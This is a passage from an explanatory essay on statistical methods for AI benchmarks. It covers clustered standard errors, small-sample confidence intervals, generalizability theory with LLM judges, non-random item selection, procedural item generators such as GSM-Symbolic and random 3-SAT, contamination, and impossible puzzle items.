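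Two sets of items can also have the same average score but differ in whether extra items or extra runs would help more. NIST compared two parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems. One part has word problems about small tables, and the other has arguments to judge as valid or invalid. A group of models averaged roughly 83 per cent on each part. Their results varied less between runs of the same table problem, but more from one table problem to another, than they did on the arguments. An evaluator would therefore gain more from extra items in the table part and from extra runs in the logic part.

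Miller warns against setting a language model's temperature to zero to reduce variance. The model then gives its most likely answer every time, which removes the within-item variance but can raise the between-item variance. Suppose that, on a set of true-or-false questions, the model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The between-item variance is 1/12 and the within-item variance is 1/6. At temperature zero, every chance becomes either 0 or 1, and the between-item variance triples to 1/4. The total for a single run is 1/4 in both cases, but at temperature zero the evaluator cannot reduce it by repeating the questions.

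The difference between two systems is easier to estimate when both attempt the same items, because an unusually hard item lowers both scores and has little effect on the difference. In one of Miller's examples, a correlation of 0.5 between the two systems' item scores cuts the variance of the difference by a third. Even then, an evaluator needs about 969 items to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a three-point difference, and nine times as many for a one-point difference.

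### Items that come in groups

These formulas assume that each item is a separate draw, but many benchmarks contain groups of related items. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. A model that misreads a passage is likely to miss several questions at once, so the questions provide less information than the same number of unrelated questions would.

Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, which economists and other social scientists already use:

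SE(clustered) = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄))

Here SE is the ordinary standard error, s̄ is the average score, and the sum runs over every ordered pair of different items i and j in the same group. If scores within a group tend to be above or below average together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. If the scores are unrelated, the products roughly cancel. If the model always gets all the items in a group right or all of them wrong, each group counts as a single observation.

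When all groups are the same size, a shorter formula from survey sampling gives nearly the same answer. The design effect is the factor by which grouping multiplies the variance:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

If items come in groups of m, and any two items in the same group have correlation ρ (rho), the variance of the average score is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be with independent items, because each item has m − 1 partners and each partner adds ρ. This factor is called the design effect. For groups of 10 with a correlation of only 0.1, it is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of 1.9, about 1.38, so 1,000 items give about the same precision as 526 independent ones.

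The loss of precision can be greater in real benchmarks. Using results from Anthropic's models, Miller found that clustering multiplied the standard error by 1.10 on the reading test RACE-H, by 1.88 on MGSM and by 3.05 on DROP. MGSM has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. A factor of 1.88 implies a design effect of about 3.5 and a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of the same problem, so the 2,500 items give roughly the same precision as 700 independent ones.

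Whether to adjust standard errors for clustering depends on the population the evaluator wants to describe. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* that correlation within groups is not a sufficient reason. The sampling reason for adjusting is that the population contains groups missing from the sample. They simulated a population with 100 groups, all of them in the sample, and the clustered standard error was 0.100 when the correct one was 0.004.

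Someone using MGSM to learn about other mathematics problems should therefore group the items by problem. Someone interested only in these 250 problems already has all the groups. For someone interested in languages outside the ten, the sample is ten languages, and adding more problems doesn't increase it.

The choice of what to resample can change a result substantially. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) measured how closely the scores of models trained from the same base would move together if the benchmark were sampled again. The correlation was 0.46 when they resampled individual items and 0.92 when they resampled whole subjects in MMLU.

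### Small sets

Evaluators usually calculate a 95 per cent confidence interval as the average score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that specialised benchmarks often have too few items for this method. For example, MLE-bench tests machine-learning engineering with 75 competitions.

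One study simulated benchmarks with known true pass rates and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. With 100 items, the nominal 95 per cent intervals contained it 92.5 per cent of the time. They did worse with fewer items, and Miller's clustered version was also unreliable on small sets.

In the extreme case, a system passes all 20 items. Its results don't vary, so the usual formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100 to 100 per cent. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which contains every true pass rate that would make the observed score unsurprising. Here it runs from about 84 to 100 per cent. A Bayesian interval that starts by treating all pass rates as equally likely gives almost the same answer.

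Both methods are easy to run, so there is little reason to use the bell curve on a few dozen items. However, they correct only how the interval is calculated. An accurate interval from 84 to 100 per cent still refers to the population from which the 20 items are supposedly a random sample.

### Uneven sampling and how to correct it

A sample can be random without giving every item the same chance. In stratified sampling, the evaluator divides the population into groups and samples each one separately. This ensures that the sample has enough rare items to draw conclusions about them, but the evaluator must then reweight the results, as with the 110 and 20 exercises earlier.

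Suppose 80 per cent of a help desk's requests are easy and 20 per cent are hard, and the evaluator tests 50 of each. The system scores 0.9 on the easy requests and 0.4 on the hard ones. The plain average is 0.65, but weighting the two scores by their share of requests gives 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80.

More generally, the evaluator weights each result by that kind of request's share of the target distribution divided by its share of the sample. Easy requests get a weight of 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 and hard ones get 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. Weighting can't correct for kinds of requests that are missing from the sample.

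The allocation also affects precision. With one run per item and 50 items from each stratum, the reweighted score has a standard error of 0.037. Testing 80 easy and 20 hard requests, to match their real shares, would lower it slightly to 0.035, but the standard error for the hard requests alone would rise from 0.07 to 0.11. An evaluator who worries mostly about hard requests should keep the equal split and accept the slightly larger error in the overall score.

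### Shorter versions of a benchmark

Running a large benchmark on a new model can be expensive, so researchers look for small subsets that give nearly the same score. In this practice, called benchmark compression, the subset is drawn from a finite population that actually exists, the full benchmark. The correct standard error therefore shrinks to zero as the subset grows to include every item.

For k items sampled at random from a benchmark of N, the usual factor of √(1/k) in the sampling error becomes √((N − k) / (k × (N − 1))). With 1,000 items in the benchmark, the error is about 5 per cent smaller for a sample of 100, and about 29 per cent smaller for a sample of 500, than for a sample of the same size from an infinite population.

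Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, tested several methods of compressing a benchmark into fewer items, using 70 benchmarks. On the 44 text benchmarks, models' scores on a random tenth of the items differed from their full scores by 3.17 percentage points on average. With a random fiftieth, the average difference was 7.37 points. The ten benchmarks for AI agents were harder to compress, with an average difference of 5.48 points for a random tenth.

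Random subsets were competitive with most of the more elaborate methods, but a few draws produced much larger errors. The cause is that models tend to fail on the same items. If a subset happens to be easy, it is easy for nearly all of them, and testing more models doesn't average the error away. Ling and colleagues therefore draw many random subsets, run a few cheap models on a pool of items, and keep the subset whose scores best match the pool. On text benchmarks this cut the average error for a tenth of the items from 3.17 to 2.67 points. (Other methods choose each item in light of the system's earlier answers.)

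A three-point error may be acceptable for checking a model during training, but it is larger than many gaps between competing models. Even a subset that reproduces the full score perfectly shares any flaws in how the full benchmark represents real work.

### Several sources of error at once

Items are only one source of chance in an evaluation. The result may also depend on who grades the answers, how the prompt is phrased and what software surrounds the model. NCME's *An Overview of Generalizability Theory* (2025) explains that the older classical test theory combines all of these into a single error term. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972), mainly for tests of people, separates them. Brennan's *Generalizability Theory* (1992) describes it as both a conceptual framework and a method for separating several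 sources of measurement error.

Each source of variation, such as items or judges, is a facet. The evaluator first says which items and judges would be acceptable substitutes for the ones in the test, and these make up the universe to which the score should generalize. A generalizability study then estimates how much of the variance in scores comes from each facet and from their interactions. A decision study uses those estimates to work out how many items and judges a future evaluation needs.

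In an AI evaluation, the thing to be measured is usually the system. Some systems are better than others overall, which gives the system variance, V(s). Some are relatively good on particular items, which gives the system-by-item interaction, V(si). Some appeal more to particular judges, which gives the system-by-judge interaction, V(sj). If we leave out the smaller remaining terms, the reliability of a ranking is:

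G = V(s) / (V(s) + V(si) / number of items + V(sj) / number of judges)

G runs from 0 to 1, and 0.8 is a conventional threshold for a usable measure. The formula omits the overall difficulty of the items because all the systems face the same ones. To judge whether a system passes a fixed mark, and not just how it ranks, an evaluator has to add item difficulty back into the formula.

Suppose V(s) is 0.010, V(si) is 0.090 and V(sj) is 0.004. If judges never disagreed about the systems, 36 items would bring G to 0.8. With one judge, G can't exceed 0.010 / 0.014, or about 0.71, however many items there are. G reaches 0.8 with two judges and 180 items, or with four judges and 60 items.

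Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured this limit with 350,000 judgments in which language models graded other systems' answers from 0 to 5. On MT-Bench, a set of conversation prompts, the highest G a single judge could reach was 0.60 with a panel of nine judges, one of them deliberately weak, and 0.798 with only the six current-generation judges. The result therefore depends on the universe of acceptable judges, which Anand reports that no published work states.

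Changing the grading method helped more than adding judges. When judges compared two answers directly, the limit rose to 0.986, so one judge was enough. However, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. An evaluator can cancel this bias by showing each pair in both orders.

The choice of benchmark can itself be a facet. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks, covering social bias, truthfulness, needless refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, programs that split up a model's work or have it check itself. Across 60,112 scored runs, the choice of benchmark explained 15.1 per cent of the variation in outcomes, and the choice of scaffold explained 0.5 per cent.

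The small figure for scaffolds hides how much a scaffold's effect can differ between models. One scaffold breaks a question into parts and often drops the multiple-choice options. With this scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 16.8 points lower on sycophancy and Llama 4 scored 18.8 points higher. An average over models would show almost no effect, so a developer who relied on it could be badly wrong about either model.

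Gringras estimated G at 0.251 for a single safety score combining the four benchmarks. If the only error came from models doing relatively well on different benchmarks, this interaction would be about 12 times as large as the overall differences between models, and it would take about 48 benchmarks of the same kind to raise G to 0.8. But the confidence interval for G runs from 0 to 0.879, or from useless to very good. Six models are too few to establish how much models differ in general, and more runs of the same six wouldn't change that. The study gives good reason to distrust a composite safety score, but doesn't show that such a score must be unreliable.

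### Items that nobody sampled

In generalizability theory, two tests are interchangeable if both are random samples from the same universe of items. The psychologist Jane Loevinger criticized this idea in *Person and Population as Psychometric Concepts* (1965). She argued that we can speak of a population only if we could, in principle, list its members. A researcher can list the pupils in a school district and choose some at random, but nobody can list all possible reasoning problems. Test authors write questions until they have enough, rather than choosing them from such a list.

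Her objection applies to most benchmarks with names like "reasoning" or "general knowledge", but not to every task. The 810,000 sums of two three-digit numbers are easy to list, and so are last year's requests to a help desk.

For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 reviewers examine how designers chose the items in 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 17.1 per cent of the benchmarks used random sampling, and 7.0 per cent used nothing else. Another 12.3 per cent relied entirely on convenience samples. The most common approach was targeted sampling, where designers define a task space and deliberately pick items from it, and 55.2 per cent used it at least in part. Only 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

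These figures depend on reviewers' judgments about what each paper did, and when two reviewers coded the same papers, their agreement was moderate. But random sampling would still be in the minority even if the errors were large.

Bean and colleagues also show how a convenient source of problems can mislead. AIME, an American mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its problem writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. Language models struggle with large numbers, but a benchmark built from AIME problems can't measure how well they reason with them. The standard error wouldn't reflect this gap, however many AIME problems the evaluator used.

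Miller supposes that the items were drawn at random from a larger population. In *Statistical Assumptions as Empirical Commitments*, the statisticians Berk and Freedman (2001) object that such a population is circular, because it is defined as whatever population would make the data a random sample. If the items are unusually easy, the imagined population is too, so no finding could show that the sample was unrepresentative of it.

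Their objection also affects the size of the standard error. They imagine a probation officer who becomes more likely to cite someone for a violation after citing the previous person. In a sample of 100 cases with 17 citations, the usual formula gives a standard error of 0.038, but the correct value is 0.058. If the officer instead looks back at one of the last four cases, the correct value is 0.062, and the dependence is very hard to detect in the data. Question writers can create similar dependence between items. An author who has just found a type of problem that a model fails is likely to write several more, and the finished file doesn't mark them as a group.

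Researchers in other fields disagree about how serious this is. Sterba (2009) found that psychology textbooks contradict one another on whether formal inference from a non-random sample is ever legitimate. Cronbach, among others, allowed it under certain conditions. Schneider (2011), in *Caveats for using statistical significance tests in research assessments*, takes the stricter view, but quotes Freedman's modest interpretation that the standard error of a convenience sample is a minimal estimate of the error. This standard error is roughly how uncertain the score would be if the sample had been random.

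Freedman's interpretation is the most useful one for benchmarks because it lets an evaluator use a standard error to reject a claim without using it to prove one. If a gap between two models is too small to distinguish from chance, even on the generous assumption that the items were sampled at random, it isn't good evidence that one model is better at the wider task. Yang and Chen examined 394 pairs of adjacent models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, and found that 391 of the gaps failed this test. The three that passed could still reflect an unrepresentative choice of items.

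### Repeating the selection: ImageNet

One way to test an imagined population is to try to sample from it again. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues did this for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that was then the standard test of image recognition. They gathered new photographs by following the original procedure as closely as they could, and tested existing models on them.

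Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new images. With 50,000 images in the original set, 10,000 in the new one and an accuracy of around 70 per cent, chance alone should produce a difference of about half a point. The drop was more than 20 times that. Memorised test images don't seem to explain it, because the best models on the old set generally remained the best on the new one. We would expect models that led by memorising the old images to lose that lead on new ones.

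The selection rule mattered far more. Recht and colleagues had shown each candidate photograph to several paid workers and recorded how many agreed that it matched its label. The 11-to-14-point drop came from a set that the researchers matched to the original on this agreement rate. They also drew two other sets from the same candidates and tested the same models on them. Average accuracy was about 3 points below the original on photographs with at least 70 per cent agreement, and about 2 points above it on those with the highest agreement.

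In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Logan Engstrom and colleagues explained much of the remaining drop in accuracy. Agreement among a handful of workers is a noisy measure of how clear an image is, and the new candidates were of lower average quality than the old photographs. Matching the two sets on that measure therefore selected new images that seemed as clear as the old ones but were less clear on average.

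As a simplified example, suppose each worker has a 90 per cent chance of agreeing on a clear photograph and a 50 per cent chance on an unclear one, and we keep photographs on which exactly seven workers out of ten agree. The measured agreement rate of the photographs we keep is always 70 per cent, but their true rate is about 83 per cent if 90 per cent of the source is clear and about 63 per cent if only half is. After correcting for this effect, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that only 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

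These models are long out of date, but the result still applies to anyone who builds a "new version" of a benchmark. Even a careful team that followed published instructions drew items from a different population, which changed the models' scores but largely preserved their order.

### Keeping only what models fail

Designers sometimes choose items based on how models perform on them. For Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions that appeared in 2025, the organisers first gave each question to several leading models of the time. They rejected questions the models could answer, with some allowance for lucky guesses on multiple-choice items, and sent the rest to human reviewers. When the exam came out, these models scored below 10 per cent.

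That low score was largely due to the filter, because the organisers had already removed the questions those models could answer. It therefore doesn't show that the models would fail nine-tenths of expert questions in general. The set is useful for its intended purpose of leaving room for later models to improve.

The filter can also distort comparisons. The model described earlier, whose chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1, averages 50 per cent over all candidate questions. If we keep only the questions it fails on one attempt, it will average 33 per cent on a second attempt. Another model with the same overall average, but unrelated strengths and weaknesses, will still average 50 per cent. The 17-point gap arises only because the first model was used to filter the questions. Real models tend to fail the same questions, so the actual distortion is probably smaller, but it still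 puts the models used in the filter at a disadvantage.

Test designers have known about this kind of problem for decades. The testing company Caveon cites Jason Millman's 1974 warning that choosing items by their statistics "destroys the random selection process". Millman still allowed designers to use such statistics to find and remove faulty items.

There can be good reasons to use items that don't represent ordinary requests. Anand built a set of items on which systems' scores differed widely, and in a small pilot this raised the variance between systems about a hundredfold. Such a set separates systems efficiently, but you can infer little from its average score about ordinary requests, many of which every system can handle or none can.

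### Claims that survive without a random sample

An evaluator can always treat the benchmark as the whole population. Berk and Freedman give the example of a shelter for victims of domestic abuse that wants to know how many current residents would like a restraining order. The shelter needs no sampling theory if the purpose is to plan for those residents. Similarly, a company that must process 400 particular contracts can test a system on all 400 and report the result with a standard error that covers only within-item variance. The company can't be certain from that result how the system will do on the next 400.

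A failure can also be informative without a random sample. If a model gives dangerous instructions once and testers can reproduce the result, the model is capable of giving them. A test that finds no harmful answers is less conclusive, and Kaur (2026) calculates how much it can show in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Suppose testers use 520 prompts, the size of a well-known safety benchmark, and a model passes if it gives no harmful answers. A model that gives harmful answers 1 per cent of the time would pass only about once in 200 tests, so a pass is strong evidence against that rate. But a model that gives them 0.1 per cent of the time would pass 59 per cent of tests, and one with half that rate would pass 77 per cent, so the test can barely distinguish between those two rates.

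All of Kaur's calculations assume roughly independent trials, and they apply to deployment only if the prompts also represent real use. If the 520 prompts are crude requests that every developer has trained against, passing all of them doesn't put an upper bound on the rate of harm from more skilful requests.

Comparing systems usually requires weaker assumptions than interpreting their absolute scores. If one system leads on every kind of item, reweighting can't reverse the order, and the ImageNet replication suggests that large gaps often remain when items are selected by a new rule. To draw further conclusions about untested tasks, the evaluator has to argue from the subject matter that they resemble the tested ones. The standard error doesn't help with this, but someone who knows medicine can judge whether questions about adult asthma are a fair guide to questions about childhood asthma.

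A hospital that has a record of the 50,000 questions its patients asked last year can list its whole population of tasks, which most benchmark designers can't do. It can draw 300 of those questions at random and have clinicians grade the model's answers. The standard error then estimates how far the score on the sample is likely to be from the score on all 50,000. Applying the result to next year still requires assuming that patients will ask similar questions, which the hospital can check by sampling new questions every few months.

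## Items produced by a generator

The designer of an arithmetic test can specify every possible item by writing down the rule that produces them. A program that follows such a rule is a generator. Its possible outputs are the task space M, and its random choices set the weights p. Hernández-Orallo says that a problem generator "actually defines M and p". Loevinger's objection that nobody can list all possible reasoning problems doesn't apply to generated items, since anyone with the program can work out which items it can produce and how likely each one is.

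### Item forms

Educational testers worked out how to generate test items from rules long before AI researchers did. In *A "Universe-Defined" System of Arithmetic Achievement Tests* (1968), Hively, Patterson and Page built tests from item forms, which are fixed layouts with gaps and rules for what may fill each gap. One form might produce subtractions that need borrowing, and another subtractions that don't. Together, the forms define a universe of items before anyone sits the test. Caveon credits H. G. Osburn with the point, made in the same year, that if the tester draws items at random from such a universe, a pupil's score is an unbiased estimate of their score on all of it.

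Computers later took over filling the gaps, and psychologists now call the practice automatic item generation. Gierl and Lai (2025), in *Automated Item Generation*, compare the template to a mould and use an example from a medical licensing exam to show that the method isn't limited to mathematics.

Test designers distinguish radicals, features that change what an item demands of the test-taker, from incidentals, which are surface details. In a word problem, the number of steps is a radical and the shopper's name is an incidental. These labels are predictions about how test-takers will behave, and a prediction that holds for schoolchildren may fail for a language model.

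### A generator for subtraction

A simple generator picks a whole number a from 100 to 999 and a whole number b from 10 to 99, with every value in each range equally likely. It then prints "What is a − b?" and stores the answer. It can produce 900 × 90 = 81,000 items, each with a probability of 1/81,000.

Raising the upper limit for b from 99 to 999 doesn't change how the question looks, but b can now be larger than a, so 45.4 per cent of the answers are negative. A system that subtracts perfectly but never writes a minus sign would score 100 per cent on the first version and 54.6 per cent on the second.

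A designer can also change the weights without changing the possible items. Suppose the program first decides, with equal chances, whether b has two digits or three, and then picks any number of that length. It can still produce the same 891,000 items, but b now has two digits half the time instead of 9 per cent.

| Rule for choosing b | Possible items | Negative answers | Score without minus signs |
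|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 99, equally likely | 81,000 | 0% | 100% |
| 10 to 999, equally likely | 891,000 | 45.4% | 54.6% |
| Two or three digits with equal chances, then any such number | 891,000 | 25.0% | 75.0% |

Published generators have gaps of this kind too. *LPDS* (Mondorf, Bell et al., 2026) reproduces a template from FinChain, a set of finance problems. Each item gives a company's tax expense and the taxes it owed at the start and end of the year, and the system must calculate how much cash the company paid in tax. The answer is the expense minus the increase in taxes owed. But the template requires the taxes owed at the end of the year to be at least as large as those at the start, so they never fall. A system that always subtracted the absolute difference between the two amounts would get every item right, but would be wrong about any company whose taxes owed had fallen.

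### Random 3-SAT: one generator, easy and hard problems

*Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2025) presents 3-SAT, a standard logic problem in computer science, as ordering food for a group. Each guest names three dishes and says whether they like or dislike each one. A guest is satisfied if the order includes at least one dish they like or leaves out at least one they dislike. The solver has to find an order that satisfies everyone, or report that none exists. The dishes correspond to the variables in 3-SAT, and the guests to the clauses.

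The standard generator takes the number of variables and the number of clauses as input. For each clause, it picks three different variables at random and flips a coin for each variable to decide between "like" and "dislike". In *Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems*, Mitchell, Selman and Levesque (1992) noted that random formulas were often surprisingly easy to solve. They showed that the right parameter values make the formulas hard, and proposed these hard formulas as a benchmark for solving programs.

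Difficulty depends on the ratio of clauses to variables, or here of guests to dishes. A random order satisfies any one guest with probability 7/8, because it fails only if it goes against all three of the guest's preferences. With 100 dishes and 200 guests, a puzzle has on average 2^100 × (7/8)^200 solutions, or about 3 × 10^18, and a solver soon finds one. With 800 guests there is almost never a solution, and a solver that fixes one dish at a time quickly runs into contradictions. In between, a solver can make a mistake and fix many more dishes before discovering it. Difficulty for solvers of this type peaks at a ratio of about 4.3, close to the point where half of all random formulas have a solution. Crawford and Auton plotted difficulty against the ratio for formulas with 200 variables. They argue that the region beyond the peak also matters, because showing that a solution to an optimisation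 problem can't be improved requires proving that a problem has no solution.

The same formulas can be easy for one program and hard for another, so the ratio alone does not measure difficulty. In *Random 3-SAT* (2003), Coarfa, Demopoulos and colleagues ran three solvers built on different principles and measured how running time grew as they added variables at a fixed ratio. For a solver called GRASP, growth changed from polynomial to exponential at a ratio of about 3.8. For CPLEX, the change came near 3. For CUDD, which builds a compact description of all the solutions instead of searching for one, it came between 0.1 and 0.5, and running time had no peak near 4.3.

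Hazra and colleagues gave about 5,000 random formulas to language models from late 2024 and early 2025. Each formula had at most ten variables, so a computer could instantly check every combination of values, of which there were at most 1,024. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did well when the ratio of clauses to variables was low or high, but their accuracy fell to about 10 per cent in the hard region in between. DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, did better in the hard region than the others did in the easy ones.

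These models are all out of date, but the results still show how much a single 3-SAT score depends on the generator's settings. GPT-4o would score about 10 per cent if every formula had a ratio near 4.3, and much higher if few did.

### Memorised items and the "big switch"

When a benchmark is small and public, a system can do well without being able to do the task. Hernández-Orallo describes a technique called the "big switch", in which the system identifies the problem and applies a solution that somebody stored for it. A language model can acquire stored solutions by accident, because it is trained on huge amounts of internet text and may memorise any test questions and answers that the text includes. Researchers call this contamination.

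Storing answers is much less useful when a generator produces the test items. A system that has stored the answers to 1,319 fixed test questions scores 100 per cent on them. The same number of stored answers would cover 0.15 per cent of the possible items from the second subtraction generator above.

Contestants in a 2025 Google programming contest had to write the shortest program they could to solve each of 400 puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle gives a few examples of one small coloured grid turned into another, and the solver has to work out the rule. With so few grids per puzzle, a contestant could have written a program that recognised them and printed stored answers. To prevent this, the organisers generated 100,000 further examples, an average of 250 per puzzle, and accepted a program only if it got all the examples for its puzzle right (Moffitt 2025,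 *ARC-GEN*). A program that stored that many grids would be far too long to win.

In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, agents were often tested on the same video game levels they had trained on. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI introduced Procgen, a set of 16 games in which a program generates every level. They trained agents on sets of between 100 and 100,000 levels and tested them on levels from the full range the program could generate. Agents trained on small sets did much better on the levels they knew than on new ones, and in some games the gap closed only after 10,000 training levels. Other agents trained on levels in a fixed order and seemed to make steady progress, but tests with the levels in a random order showed that they had learned almost nothing general about the game.

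### GSM-Symbolic

Cobbe also led the team behind GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems that became a standard test for language models. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) treated its popularity as a reason to suspect contamination. They turned 100 of its 1,319 test questions into templates, with gaps for names and numbers, and conditions to keep the answers sensible. They generated 50 versions of each template, which gave them 50 new tests of 100 questions each. They compared 25 models' scores on these tests with the same models' scores on the original 100 questions. In a further experiment, GSM-NoOp, they added remarks that sound relevant but don't affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and the added remark is that five of them are a bit smaller than average. The right total is 190, but two models subtracted the small ones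 and answered 185.

| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 22.4 |
| Llama3-8B-instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

For 21 of the 25 models, the original score was on the high side of the range of new scores, often more than one standard deviation above their mean. Changing the numbers had more effect than changing only the names, so a template designer can't assume that the numbers are incidental for these models. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that some of the original questions had leaked into the training data, and conclude that the models were matching patterns rather than reasoning.

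The evidence for leakage is weaker than it looks. The paper's significance test treats each model's score on the original 100 questions as exact, although 100 questions is a small sample. The paper acknowledges that the drops aren't statistically significant under the two-sample test its critics prefer. The fact that 21 of the 25 models' scores fell is also weak evidence, because all 25 took the same original questions, which may have had slightly easier numbers than the templates usually produce.

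Mirzadeh and colleagues also emphasise how much each model's score varied across the 50 tests. Gemma2-9B's scores varied by more than 12 points, with a standard deviation of about 3. That is no more than we should expect from a model with a 79 per cent chance of getting each question right, independently of the others, which would have a standard deviation of about 4. The variation does show that the model could solve some versions of a question and not others, since otherwise all 50 scores would have been the same.

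The much larger drops in the last column are harder to explain away, but they come from adding a distracting remark to the items. This creates a different task space instead of redrawing items from the same task distribution, so a model could have genuinely mastered the original tasks and still be bad at ignoring distractions.

### How validity conditions change the weights

The conditions that keep generated items sensible also affect p, in ways that the listed ranges don't show. In one GSM-Symbolic template, which Mondorf and colleagues reproduce, a cook peels between 4 and 15 shrimps a minute and sautés them in batches whose size is a multiple of 5 from 20 to 50. The question is how long she needs for a total that is a multiple of 10 from 60 to 200. Both the peeling rate and the batch size must divide the total exactly.

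If the program gives every value an equal chance and discards combinations that break the conditions, only 131 of the 1,260 combinations remain. Totals of 110, 130, 170 and 190 never occur, because no permitted batch size divides them. Peeling rates of 11 and 13 never occur either. Rates of 5 and 10 make up 41 per cent of the items, although they are only two of the twelve listed values. The template therefore tests division by 5 and 10 more than anything else, although nobody chose that emphasis. A designer can discover this by generating a few thousand items and counting how often each value appears.

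### Searching for the hardest variants

Most evaluators who use templates draw a few versions of each at random. Mondorf and colleagues argue that this can make a model look more robust than it is, because a random draw may miss the versions the model fails on. Their method searches for those versions.

The search method first collects 200 correct answers that the model has given to other versions of the same template, and records the model's internal activity while it wrote them. It then measures how far the model's activity on a new version departs from that pattern. A large distance suggests that the model's reasoning has gone wrong. When one version that Llama-3.1-8B got wrong on GSM-Symbolic was compared with one it got right, the wrong one had the larger distance 80 per cent of the time. The model's uncertainty about its words was useless for predicting which versions it would get wrong.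 The search starts from one version, changes the names and numbers one gap at a time, and keeps the changes that increase the distance.

The search found accuracy drops, relative to the original problems, up to five times as large as those from random sampling. Since every version has the same underlying logic, the drops are good evidence that the models hadn't fully mastered the templates. But the result is close to a worst-case score, so it isn't an estimate of Φ for the template. The search also adapts to each model, so two models are tested on different items.

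The paper came out in May 2026, but the models it tested (from the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Phi-4 families) date from 2024. Even in 2024, GPT-4o's score on school mathematics barely fell when the names and numbers in the problems were changed, and the best current models would probably do at least as well. The search could still be useful on harder templates, such as the engineering problems that Mondorf and colleagues also used.

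### Memorising the template

A system that has stored answers will fail on items with new numbers, but one that has stored methods can still solve them. GSM-Symbolic has 100 templates, and a "big switch" with 100 positions could recognise each one, pick out the numbers and apply the right formula. It would score perfectly on freshly generated items but could not solve items from a 101st template. Whether this counts as cheating depends on what the score is claimed to measure. The system can solve these 100 types of problem, but its score is badly misleading if the target distribution is school mathematics in general.

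Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, question whether unseen items are enough to show that a model has learned something general. They trained small language models by reinforcement learning, once on a benchmark's training questions and once on its test questions, and gave both versions the test. On GSM8K, a Qwen2.5 model with seven billion parameters scored 91.7 per cent after learning from the training questions and 91.9 per cent after learning from the test questions. On MATH, a harder set, both versions scored 74.0 per cent. When the researchers instead trained models to imitate written solutions, training on the test questions gave 64.2 per cent on MATH, against 42.0 per cent for training on the training questions.

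Chen and colleagues take the near-equal scores as a sign that the benchmarks' training and test questions are too alike for the test to measure generalisation. That is plausible, but another explanation is that training on the test questions didn't lead the model to memorise the answers. A model trained on the MATH test questions evidently hadn't memorised them, since it still missed 26 per cent. Fresh items can expose memorisation only where it has happened. The near-equal scores don't show whether the model learned a broad skill or a set of methods that suits both halves of the benchmark. To find out, an evaluator needs templates that differ in structure from those in training.

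The design effect also applies to items that share a template. If scores on two versions of a GSM-Symbolic question have a correlation of 0.5, the 5,000 generated items give about as much information about school mathematics as 196 independent items would. Generating more versions would barely increase that number, so a larger benchmark needs more templates, which people usually have to write by hand.

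### Items unlike real ones

Hernández-Orallo warns that it is hard to write a generator that rules out "unusable or Frankenstein problems", which follow all the rules but which nobody would ever face. He suggests starting from real cases and varying them, or using simulators.

Random 3-SAT illustrates the difficulty. Engineers who check circuit designs turn their problems into SAT formulas with structure that random formulas lack. Coarfa and colleagues add that in applications such as planning and scheduling, problems typically grow in size while the ratio of clauses to variables stays fixed. Experiments that vary the ratio at a constant size therefore don't show how a solver will perform as problems grow. So even an evaluator who knows M and p exactly may be using the wrong ones for the decision at hand.

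### Impossible items: the river-crossing dispute

A generator can also produce items that have no correct answer. The best-known case comes from a 2025 Apple paper, *The Illusion of Thinking*. The paper tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle of increasing size, and reported that accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size.

In one of the puzzles, actors and their agents have to cross a river. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The boat held two people when there were two or three pairs, and three people when there were more. No more than five pairs can cross with a three-person boat, but the Apple group also tested larger numbers and counted every failure against the models.

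Alex Lawsen pointed this out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a short reply he wrote with Anthropic's model Claude Opus. Even a perfect solver would have scored zero on those items. Lawsen raised a related objection to the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs. The shortest solution for 15 discs has 32,767 moves, and he argued that a model asked to list them all would reach the length limit on its answers.

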